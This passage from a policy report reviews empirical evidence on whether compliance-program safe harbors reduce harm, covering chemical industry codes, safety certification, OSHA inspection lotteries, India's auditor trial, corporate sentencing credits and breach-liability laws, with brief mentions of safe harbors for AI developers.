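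Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But with that adjustment, the estimate of the program's effect depends only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and used a different correction for selection. They looked for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do that work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant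 in Louisiana becomes a member too, even though nobody has pressed that plant to change. Researchers can use differences in membership that arise this way to estimate how membership affects pollution.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Average pollution across all plants was falling by 4% a year, so membership canceled out about four years of progress. The size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per worker and found no average effect in most of its analyses and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. The method could also mislead if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, because the extra pollution there would look like an effect of membership. The evidence that the code failed to reduce pollution is stronger than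 the evidence that it made pollution worse.

King and Lenox suggest how a pollution code could backfire. If outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones, a heavy polluter can use membership as a "smoke screen". It shares the group's reputation, faces less pressure from neighbors and campaigners, and can make less effort to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that regulators may inspect members less often. Responsible Care offered members no legal relief but may have given them some informally, so these studies don't perfectly isolate the effect of internal controls.

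The code seems to have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar correction for selection at 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety performance improved. Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents, since a fire destroys equipment and stops production, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbors. Members may have followed the safety practices and neglected the pollution practices because only the safety practices were worth the money.

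All three studies cover the years when members assessed themselves. Since 2005, the association has required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### Safety and environmental systems with outside certification

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workplace safety. It required firms to have certain procedures but not to reach a particular injury rate, so a firm could in principle earn a certificate without becoming safer. The firm also chose and paid the certification body that audited its system.

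Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies to government injury data on American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers combined matching with difference-in-differences to remove this selection effect, and found that certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20% and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%.

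This is the best available estimate of the controls effect for workplace safety, because it covers two decades, corrects for selection and involves no exemption from inspections. But a new manager or an important customer might have prompted both the certification and some of the improvement. Matching could also have picked comparison workplaces that looked safe only because of a few lucky years, a risk described earlier.

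*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification, in a sample of 211 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. The gains were larger at firms whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that a fault in one part could spread quickly to others. Formal procedures may help most where no single employee can see how the whole operation works.

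ISO 45001, a newer standard based on OHSAS 18001, has quickly become the third most popular management standard in the world. Viswanathan and colleagues think it will also identify safer workplaces. That is plausible, but as the certificate becomes more common, customers may begin to expect it of every supplier. More firms would then seek it only to keep their contracts, and the average benefit could shrink.

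The evidence on ISO 14001, the corresponding standard for environmental management, is harder to interpret. Toffel and Short cite five studies suggesting that programs with monitoring and certification can improve compliance or performance, including two papers by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, from 2004 and 2005, on certified programs. They also cite seven studies that found little connection between self-regulation and either outcome. The programs' requirements differed so much that comparing the number of studies on each side tells us little. ISO 14001 certification also doesn't require a firm to reach a particular level of emissions, so a certified firm can still pollute heavily.

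### Programs that reward controls with cheaper insurance

Some governments reward safety programs with lower insurance premiums, without changing inspections. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance to firms with a certified safety committee of managers and workers. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010) matched participating firms with similar non-participants. Firms with high injury rates were more likely to join, possibly because the discount saves more money for firms that pay high premiums.

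Injuries fell no faster at participating firms than elsewhere. They did fall at firms that trained their committee members as the program required, but so many firms ignored this and other requirements that the program had no detectable effect overall. The training may not have caused the decline, because firms that train their committees probably take safety more seriously in other ways too. But the finding matches the California result, in which training also had the most consistent link to fewer injuries.

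Ontario began a more demanding program in November 2019. A firm works with an approved adviser on topics it chooses from a list, and has up to a year to implement the measures and have them validated. It earns a rebate on its insurance premiums and a badge. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 1,680 participating firms with non-participants of the same size and industry group that had similar injury histories, and followed them for up to four years.

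Overall, the program had no statistically significant effect on injuries that caused lost work time. That total included COVID-19 infections, which counted as workplace injuries but which the program wasn't designed to prevent. Without those cases, injuries fell relative to non-participants by 9% among firms that joined in the first five months and by 11% among those that joined in the following year.

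The benefit seemed to grow with time. Among the earliest participants, injuries (excluding COVID-19 cases) were 5% lower than expected in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 15% lower in the fourth. We would expect this growth if firms needed time to change how they worked, whereas regression to the mean would more likely have appeared at once.

The effect also varied by industry. Manufacturers had 19% fewer injuries, excluding COVID-19 cases, but construction firms showed no clear improvement, and health care firms seemed to do somewhat worse than non-participating ones. Sivaraj and colleagues examined many subgroups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a program that suits a factory may not suit a hospital, where many injuries come from lifting patients or from patients' behavior.

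### Why the results differ

Several of the programs demanded similar controls on paper. They differed much more in how anyone checked that firms were using them.

| Program | Who checked | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, written program | Inspectors, who asked for the document | None detected |
| California, specific duties | Inspectors who looked further | 20% fewer injuries in one data set, no effect in another |
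| Responsible Care before certification | Each firm checked itself | No reduction in pollution and perhaps an increase, but better accident performance |
| Pennsylvania safety committees | State auditors | None overall, because many firms didn't comply |
| Ontario's safety program | Validation of each completed plan | 9–11% fewer injuries, excluding COVID-19 |
| OHSAS 18001 | Private auditors | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |

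This fits the economic models described earlier, in which firms fake their compliance programs unless somebody is likely to notice. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that audits aren't enough if firms can ignore the requirements and stay in the program.

However, six results from different industries can't show that outside checks caused the difference. The programs with the best results dealt with injuries, which are expensive for the employer, while the worst result concerned pollution, which mostly harms other people. The improvement in accidents under Responsible Care also came without outside certification. A firm's own interest in preventing a harm may matter as much as who checks its controls. If so, internal controls will need the closest outside checks where the harm falls mainly on people outside the firm.

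These differences also affect how to read Darnall and Sides's 2008 meta-analysis, which found no advantage for participants in voluntary environmental programs. The average effect across many programs can be zero because none of them works, or because a few good ones are outnumbered by programs that require almost nothing. The meta-analysis is good evidence against assuming that a voluntary environmental program works. It is weaker evidence about safety programs with demanding audits, and it was published long before the OHSAS 18001 and Ontario studies.

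The OHSAS 18001 estimate gives a rough idea of how much of VPP's claimed success could be real. VPP members' injury rates are 53% below their industries' averages. If VPP's controls also prevent 20% of injuries and the exemption from inspections makes no difference, their rates would be about 41% below average without the program. Selection and measurement error would then account for about 41 of the 53 percentage points, and the controls for the other 12.

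The same figure determines how much relief can increase injuries before a safe harbor does more harm than good. Suppose a firm has 100 injuries a year and will adopt better controls only in return for relief. If the controls cut injuries to 80, the safe harbor still reduces harm as long as relaxed oversight raises injuries from that level by less than 25%. If the controls cut injuries only to 90, as in Ontario, the limit is about 11%. If the controls are cosmetic, any increase leaves the firm with more injuries than before.

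## Experiments on inspections and auditors

No researcher seems to have assigned firms to a safe harbor at random, so no experiment measures the combined effect of controls and relief. But researchers have run experiments, or come close to it, on two of the parts, inspections and private audits. An inspection seems to reduce injuries by about 9%, and members lose that protection when inspectors stop coming. But inspectors visit most workplaces so rarely that a small improvement in controls would make up for the loss. The more worrying result for safe harbors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the auditors hid most violations.

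In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a congressional hearing on VPP, Levine (2012) said that following members over time is a poor substitute for an experiment. A firm can qualify after its injuries fall by chance, and the drop then looks like a result of the program.

### Random inspections in California

The testimony took its title from a study that Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) had just published in *Science*. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency hadn't selected, all of them single-site firms with at least 10 employees. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as the selected firm and had gone at least two years without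 an inspection. If several firms qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in size.

The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few very large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records, reported injury rates at plants of that size more than doubled.

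The table shows the estimated effects of an inspection. The intervals for injuries and their cost are converted from a log scale.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injury claims | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

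Inspections may have reduced costs more than the number of injuries because they mainly prevented expensive injuries, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

The study found no sign of job losses, and the interval for employment makes a large average loss unlikely, though some firms could still have lost jobs. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but didn't fine. Employment rose by about 5% at plants with fines below $100 per worker, and their chance of closing halved. At plants with larger fines, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closing rose by 70%. Watson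 suggests that small fines tend to concern hazards that were profitable to fix anyway. An exemption from inspections could therefore save some firms from serious costs and leave others with problems that they would have profited from fixing.

Levine described the study as a randomized trial, the "gold standard" of evidence, but a Department of Labor review classified it as nonexperimental and rated its evidence as moderate. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they created a comparison group by matching. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

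### A national lottery

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) avoided this problem by using OSHA's own records of which workplaces were in the random draw. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in its survey of dangerous industries. Most of its local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so software picked some at random. The study covers 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010, of which the software picked 6,977. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

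The result is less certain than its close match with California suggests. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the research, emphasizes the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. In that analysis, serious injuries fell by only 3% at the workplaces OSHA picked and by 4% at those it inspected, and chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time. The 3% and 4% estimates are probably too low, because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces it had not initially picked. By the fourth year after the lottery, it had inspected 78% of the workplaces it picked and 28% of the others. The 9% estimate adjusts for this, but the adjustment is difficult because the two groups were inspected at different times.

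Even by the lower estimates, the injuries an inspection prevents would cost society far more than the inspection costs the government. According to Arnold Ventures, the 4% reduction amounts to 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Johnson and colleagues put the cost to society of a serious injury at about $53,500, so this reduction is worth roughly $43,000. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, although employers also had to pay to fix what inspectors found.

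### Workplaces just above and below a cutoff

Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same OSHA program by comparing workplaces just above and just below its cutoff for priority inspection. In one year, for example, OSHA gave priority to workplaces with more than 15 serious cases per 100 workers, meaning cases that led to missed days, restricted work or a job transfer. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is probably similar to one at 14.9, but OSHA was much more likely to inspect it. A sudden drop in later injuries at the cutoff would therefore probably be due to inspections.

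Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points. Just above the cutoff, the later injury rate was about 0.4 cases per 100 workers lower than the trend below the cutoff would predict. Since fewer than a quarter of these workplaces were inspected because of the cutoff, Li and Singleton divided the drop by 0.227 and estimated that an inspection reduced injuries by 1.8 cases per 100 workers, or about 20%.

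That is twice the reduction found in the two lottery studies. Johnson and colleagues also tried the cutoff method and got 22%. They suggest that the difference may arise because workplaces near the cutoff respond more to inspections, and because the cutoff estimate covers only the first year afterward, while the 9% lottery estimate is an average over five years. Li and Singleton found no effect in the second or third year. If injuries fell by 20% for one year and then returned to their old level, the average reduction over five years would be only 4%.

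The 20% figure is also less reliable because Li and Singleton had to link injury records to inspection records by name and address, and missed links could have inflated the estimate by about a fifth. They found no clear change in the total injury rate. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) applied the cutoff method to a single year's list. According to Li and Singleton, it found a small effect that could easily be due to chance, and they got the same result when they used only that year's data.

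A broader review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), pooled 12 studies and found an even larger reduction, with 25% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces. But the results varied enormously, and most of the studies did not assign inspections at random. The two most recent studies, including the national lottery study, showed a combined reduction of 11%. The most reasonable estimate for dangerous workplaces is therefore a reduction of about 9%.

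### Would a safe firm lose as much?

Members of a safe harbor such as VPP are unlike the workplaces in these studies. The California firms were about three times as risky as the state's average firm. Workplaces at the top of OSHA's national list had 12.8 serious cases per 100 workers, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces.

An inspector may find fewer hazards to correct at a firm with good controls, which would make the percentage reduction smaller. But good managers may respond better to what an inspector tells them. In Li and Singleton's study, inspections raised the share of workplaces with no serious cases by about 11 percentage points, while the worst tenth hardly improved. All of these workplaces already had high injury rates, so the result is only weak evidence about safer ones. If a member's program is cosmetic and its low injury rate was luck, it will probably lose as much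 as any other firm.

Even if an inspection reduces injuries by the same percentage everywhere, it prevents more of them at a more dangerous workplace. At a site with 100 workers and eight injuries a year, a 9% reduction prevents 0.72 injuries annually. At a site of the same size with one injury a year, it prevents 0.09. Moving the inspector from the second site to the first would prevent eight times as many injuries.

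Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to choose workplaces. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) puts the gain at up to 16,000 injuries prevented over a decade. But OSHA doesn't need a safe harbor to target inspections this way. A list based on injury rates already leaves out most safe workplaces, so exempting them frees few inspectors.

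An exemption also removes the threat of inspection, which may keep firms careful even when no inspector comes. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing uninspected workplaces on either side of OSHA's cutoffs. Those just above had faced a much higher risk of inspection but had no fewer injuries afterward. However, OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and managers couldn't easily predict the cutoffs, so they had little reason to respond to the higher risk. A VPP member knows it is exempt, so removing the threat could have a larger effect under a safe harbor.

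### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If government inspectors come less often, a safe harbor depends more on private auditors. In Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year trial in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system. 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programs, describes it as the first randomized trial of an environmental regulation. The trial included 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

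Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, and the fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency then visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the old system typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. They therefore caught at most 12% of the violators. In the earlier hypothetical example of cosmetic programs, every firm fakes its program if the chance of detection is that low.

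The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a reduction of that size would make a plant at the median cleaner than about 58% of plants. The legal limits hadn't changed, so plants seem to have cleaned up because the regulator was now more likely to learn how much they polluted.

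The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, the adequate fee and the repeat measurements all began together. The bonus started a year later for every auditor in the new system at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of growing experience. A government that copied only the random assignment might see a much smaller improvement. If the fee is too low to cover the measurements, for example, even an auditor with no reason to please the plant may invent the numbers.

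Auditors chosen by the firm don't always fail. Injuries fell by 20% after firms had their safety systems certified under OHSAS 18001, even though the firms chose and paid the certifiers. But these firms had their own reasons to want fewer injuries, whereas a plant in Gujarat gained little from cleaner air. The certified firms also didn't need the certificate to avoid a penalty. A safe harbor that granted relief for a certificate would give careless firms a new reason to look for a lenient auditor, so a similar drop might not follow.

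An agency can check an auditor's smoke reading by measuring the chimney again, but it can't so easily check an auditor's judgment of whether managers listen to safety complaints or whether an AI developer tested its model thoroughly.

### How much must better controls achieve?

These results allow a rough estimate of how much a member's new controls must reduce injuries to make up for the inspections it no longer gets. The calculation assumes that the member would otherwise face the same chance of an inspection every year, that each inspection reduces injuries by a fixed percentage for a fixed number of years, and that a second inspection during that time adds nothing. The break-even point is then

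required reduction from controls = reduction per inspection × share of the time that a recent inspection is still having an effect

For example, a workplace with a 5.1% chance of inspection each year has a 23% chance of at least one inspection in five years. If an inspection reduces injuries by 9.4% for five years, a workplace that is no longer inspected loses an expected injury reduction of 2.2% (23% of 9.4%). Workers are safer overall if controls reduce injuries by more than 2.2%.

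The table uses three inspection rates. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, according to The Regulatory Review. Li and Singleton studied rounds of inspections that usually lasted about a year. In each round, OSHA made routine inspections at 5.1% of the workplaces in their study that were below its main cutoff and 30.3% of those above it.

| Workplace | Chance of inspection per year | 9.4% reduction for five years | 20% reduction for one year | 20% reduction for five years |
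|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average workplace | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Dangerous industry, below cutoff | 5.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Dangerous industry, above cutoff | 30.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 16.7% |

The last column is a deliberately pessimistic case that combines the largest effect with the longest duration. Most VPP members would probably fall in the first two rows, where the required reduction is below 5% even in the pessimistic case, well under the 9% to 11% that Ontario's safety program achieved. A safe harbor for workplaces with very high injury rates would be much riskier, because controls as good as Ontario's would barely make up for the lost inspections and might fall short.

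OSHA may visit VPP members at least as often as it visits other workplaces. A workplace with a 5.1% annual chance of inspection is inspected about once every 20 years, while OSHA re-evaluates VPP members every three to five years. Those visits carry less threat of a fine, but they probably prevent some injuries, which would lower the break-even point.

The threat effect, by contrast, raises the required reduction. If knowing about the exemption made managers careless enough to increase injuries by 3%, the required reduction in the 2.2% case would rise to about 5%. The table is also of little use for judging the effect on rare disasters. The firms in the California study had an average of 34 employees, and a count of ordinary injuries can't show whether inspections prevent explosions at large chemical plants.

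The required reduction is an average over all members, and only controls that firms adopt because of the safe harbor count toward it. Suppose a real program reduces injuries by 10%, and members would otherwise have similar numbers of injuries. In the 2.2% case, the safe harbor breaks even if 22% of members build such a program to join. The rest could have cosmetic programs, or good ones they already ran. Reaching 22% may be harder than it seems, since many managers at Performance Track facilities said they joined because they already had most of what the program required.

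## Legal records and surveys: lower penalties and protection from lawsuits

Legislators who propose safe harbors for AI developers mostly offer protection from liability, and the studies of inspections provide little evidence about that protection. More relevant evidence comes from corporate crime, medicine and cybersecurity, where a court or an agency usually judges an organization's precautions after something has gone wrong.

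The relief seldom changes the outcome of a case. In thirty years, US courts gave credit for an effective compliance program to 11 of the 4,946 organizations they sentenced. A proposed safe harbor for doctors in Oregon would have shifted about 1% of malpractice claims in the doctors' favor. But a company that stayed out of trouble because of a good program doesn't appear in these records, so the records can't show how much harm the relief prevents.

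### What a program is worth at sentencing

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offenses, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which determines how far the fine may rise above or fall below the base.

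Every company starts with 5 points. An effective compliance program takes off 3. Cooperating with the investigation and accepting responsibility together take off 2, or 5 if the company also reported the crime promptly and before an investigation was imminent. A company gets more points if its managers took part in the crime, if it has a record of similar misconduct, or if it obstructed justice. The table shows the result for a company with a base fine of $10 million and no extra points.

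| What the company did | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | $6–12 million |
| Had an effective program | 2 | $4–8 million |
| Had an effective program, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |

For a company that cooperates, the program credit cuts the minimum fine from $6 million to $500,000. A company that reports itself gains nothing from the credit in this example, because its score is already zero. Its program still helps if it uncovers the crime early enough for the company to report it first.

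A company forfeits the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting a crime it knows about. It generally also does so if a senior executive took part in the crime or deliberately ignored it. The company can keep the credit despite the executive's involvement if the compliance chief reports directly to the board, the program caught the crime before outsiders did, the company reported it promptly, and nobody who ran the program was involved.

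The guidelines also state that failing to prevent a crime doesn't necessarily make a program ineffective. Without that rule, no program could earn the credit, since every program a sentencing judge considers has failed at least once.

Victims lose little directly when a company earns the credit, because the fine goes to the government and the judge separately orders the company to repair the harm whenever practicable.

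### Eleven organizations in thirty years

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) covers all 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced from fiscal year 1992 to 2021. Courts applied the fine rules to only 2,421 of them, partly because the rules exclude environmental crimes and several other common offenses. Only those 2,421 could earn credit for a compliance program, and 11 did, or about one in 220.

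None of the 11 had reported its own crime, and six had fewer than 50 employees. Seven received extra points because managers had taken part in, condoned or tolerated the crime, so courts sometimes judged a program effective even though it had failed to restrain the people in charge. The court records don't describe the programs in enough detail to show what persuaded the judges.

Courts still rarely give the credit. They gave it to none of 31 organizations in fiscal year 2024, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations*, and to one of 36 in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

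Grilli and colleagues found that 89.6% of the organizations had no compliance program, and suggested that this lack may contribute to criminal prosecutions. Their data can't establish this, because about 70% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms may seldom have formal programs whether or not they break the law. Testing the idea would require knowing how common programs are among similar firms that no court has sentenced.

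The share of sentenced organizations with some kind of compliance program stayed below 20% until 2018 but reached 58% by fiscal year 2021. Programs may have spread to more companies, or more programs may have been failing. The 2021 figure covers only about 90 organizations, so a change in the mix of cases could also explain much of the rise.

### Cases that never reach sentencing

Prosecutors can reward a company for its compliance program before a judge considers it. Since 1999 the Justice Department has told them to take these programs into account when deciding whether to charge a company. If prosecutors drop a case or settle it without a conviction, the company doesn't appear in the sentencing data.

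To see how much this could matter, suppose 1,000 companies commit crimes and half of them have good programs. Prosecutors decline to charge 90% of the companies with programs and charge all the others. Courts then sentence 550 companies, of which only 50, or 9%, have programs. That is close to the real figure of about 10%, even though in this example the programs made no difference to how many companies committed crimes. The low count of credits and the high share of offenders without programs are therefore poor evidence for or against the programs' effectiveness.

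The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out three main questions for prosecutors: whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors ask, for example, whether the company tests its hotline by following a report from start to finish, which is harder to fake than a written policy. They also ask how a company that uses AI makes sure the technology is used only for its intended purposes. But the guidance offers no formula, so a company can't know in advance whether its program will pass.

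In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice adopted its first policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offenses. According to the department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the causes, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses those terms can get an agreement not to prosecute, with a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the normal range. Either way, prosecutors won't impose an outside monitor. Companies whose cases prosecutors decline must still give up their gains and compensate victims.

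The policy resembles EPA's Audit Policy. Arlen and Kraakman would probably consider both too generous, because they wanted even companies that report themselves to pay a substantial penalty.

The timing also weakens the incentive to prevent crime. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) notes that fixing the causes includes putting an effective compliance program in place. A company can do that after it discovers the crime. It still needs a way to find the crime before the government learns of it, so the policy rewards detection more reliably than prevention. It also no longer counts as an aggravating circumstance if senior executives were involved. A company whose leaders took part would usually lose the program credit in court, but it could now avoid charges altogether by reporting what they did.

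### Do companies with programs break the law less?

The penalty rules seem to have encouraged companies to adopt programs. Grilli and colleagues call the wide acceptance of the criteria for an effective program the guidelines' greatest achievement, and other agencies have copied those criteria. But Stucke, in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs*, argues that corporate crime and ineffective compliance have persisted despite the incentive.

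*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) tested the guidelines' assumption that compliance programs prevent violations. It compared large American companies' ethics programs with their records of OSHA violations and found no sign that the programs reduced violations. Companies with declining profits had more violations. The finding about programs fits Krawiec's argument that companies can adopt the outward features of compliance without changing how they work.

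But the comparison may make the programs look less effective than they are. Companies have a reason to start a program just after inspectors cite them, which would make programs more common at companies with bad records. An ethics program that deals mainly with bribery or fraud may also do nothing about an unguarded machine. And the number of recorded OSHA violations depends partly on how often inspectors visit, as in the studies of member firms described earlier.

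Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer protection law. In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), they reported that many had implemented their compliance programs only partially and half-heartedly. Businesses that had faced enforcement action had more complete programs. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), they found that formal systems made some difference to how businesses managed compliance, but that managers' own commitment mattered too.

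The businesses were describing their own programs, and their answers probably made those programs look better than they were. The link with enforcement is still useful, and it matches Short and Toffel's finding that firms were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. If companies take their programs seriously because of enforcement, a safe harbor that removes the threat of enforcement may weaken the programs it is meant to encourage.

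### What a safe harbor would have done in Oregon

A medical safe harbor protects doctors who follow designated treatment guidelines. It doesn't require a compliance program, but a court faces the same question of whether a defendant who followed an approved practice should escape liability when somebody is hurt.

Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, estimated how closed Oregon malpractice claims would have ended if the state had had a safe harbor rule. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, which covers claims from 2002 to 2009, the outcome would have changed in the doctor's favor in only 1% of claims.

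KevinMD (2014), a medical commentary site, gives the numbers behind this result. Under the safe harbor, three claims would have gone in the doctor's favor, and 14 would probably have gone against doctors because they had not followed the guidelines. Separately, 41 patients would have avoided injury if their doctors had followed the guidelines. KevinMD reports that the three claims came from a total of 970, or 0.3%, so the 1% figure may refer to a smaller group of a few hundred claims. By either measure, the safe harbor would very rarely have helped a doctor.

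The main reason is probably that malpractice law already protects careful doctors. A patient must normally prove that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care. A doctor who followed a respected guideline will usually win on that point anyway, so the safe harbor adds little protection.

The 14 claims that would have gone against doctors show that a guideline can also help patients, depending on how the legislature writes the rule. If patients could cite a doctor's departure from the guideline as evidence of negligence, doctors would have lost 11 more claims overall. If only doctors could cite the guideline, they would have won three more claims and lost no additional ones, leaving three patients without compensation.

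The 41 avoidable injuries are the more important figure for judging whether a safe harbor could reduce harm. All 41 would have been avoided only if every doctor had followed the guidelines, and no safe harbor would persuade every doctor. If it persuaded one in ten of those who hadn't followed them, it would have prevented about four of the injuries. But many injured patients never file a claim, so better practice could also prevent injuries that the study didn't count.

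It is hard to say how many doctors would respond to relief that changes 1% of outcomes. Doctors may fear lawsuits more than the odds justify, so even weak protection might influence them. The American College of Physicians (2014) listed safe harbors among several promising ideas to test. A test should include whether doctors follow the guidelines more often, since the number of claims they win would be a poor measure of success.

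Relief could also affect what hospitals learn from mistakes. Some argue that fear of lawsuits keeps staff from discussing errors openly. Others reply that lawsuits uncover errors a hospital would otherwise miss and give managers a financial reason to fix the cause. A safe harbor that ended cases early would reduce the fear but also leave some of those errors undiscovered.

### Data breaches

The defense in Ohio's 2018 law, described earlier, applies to tort claims that a business's poor security led to a data breach. The recognized frameworks include one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The program's requirements depend on the business's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to update its program.

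The legislature chose in advance which frameworks count, but a court decides whether a business followed one only after a breach. If the defense succeeds, victims can lose their whole tort claim.

Several states followed with different versions:

- Utah adopted a similar defense in 2021. A business loses it if it knew of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result.
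- Connecticut's law of the same year protects a business only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their actual losses.
- Iowa passed a defense like Ohio's in 2023.
- Texas limited its 2025 law to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Like Connecticut's, it rules out only punitive damages.

Tennessee went further in 2024 by barring class actions over data breaches unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, without requiring a security program. The law is therefore not a compliance-program safe harbor, but it shows that a legislature can protect companies from lawsuits without asking for a program in return. It may also take more from victims than it appears to. If a breach costs a million people $50 each, the total loss is $50 million, but hardly anyone will sue alone for $50.

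Under the 2021 federal amendment, when the Department of Health and Human Services sets a penalty for a breach of health data or decides how long an audit should last, it must consider whether the organization had recognized security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. The amendment doesn't let the department raise a penalty because an organization lacked such practices. Victims lose little directly, because they don't receive the penalties and the amendment doesn't affect their lawsuits. The 12-month rule gives organizations a reason to act before a breach, since a program they adopt afterward doesn't count.

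The Oregon result suggests that defenses like Ohio's may change few verdicts. People who sue over a breach often have to prove that the company was careless, and a company that followed a respected framework already has good evidence that it wasn't. The defense may still help a company that doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable, because the law lists the frameworks that qualify. A small business with no security staff probably benefits most from that list. A national company benefits less, because customers in other states can often sue under other laws.

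Comparing the number of breaches before and after these laws would be a weak test of whether they reduce harm. A company with better monitoring finds breaches it would once have missed, so reported breaches could rise while security improves. Many companies also run one security program across states with and without safe harbors, which would hide any difference between the states. The amount of data that criminals steal and later misuse would be a better measure, but it is much harder to observe.

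### Approval before harm or review afterward

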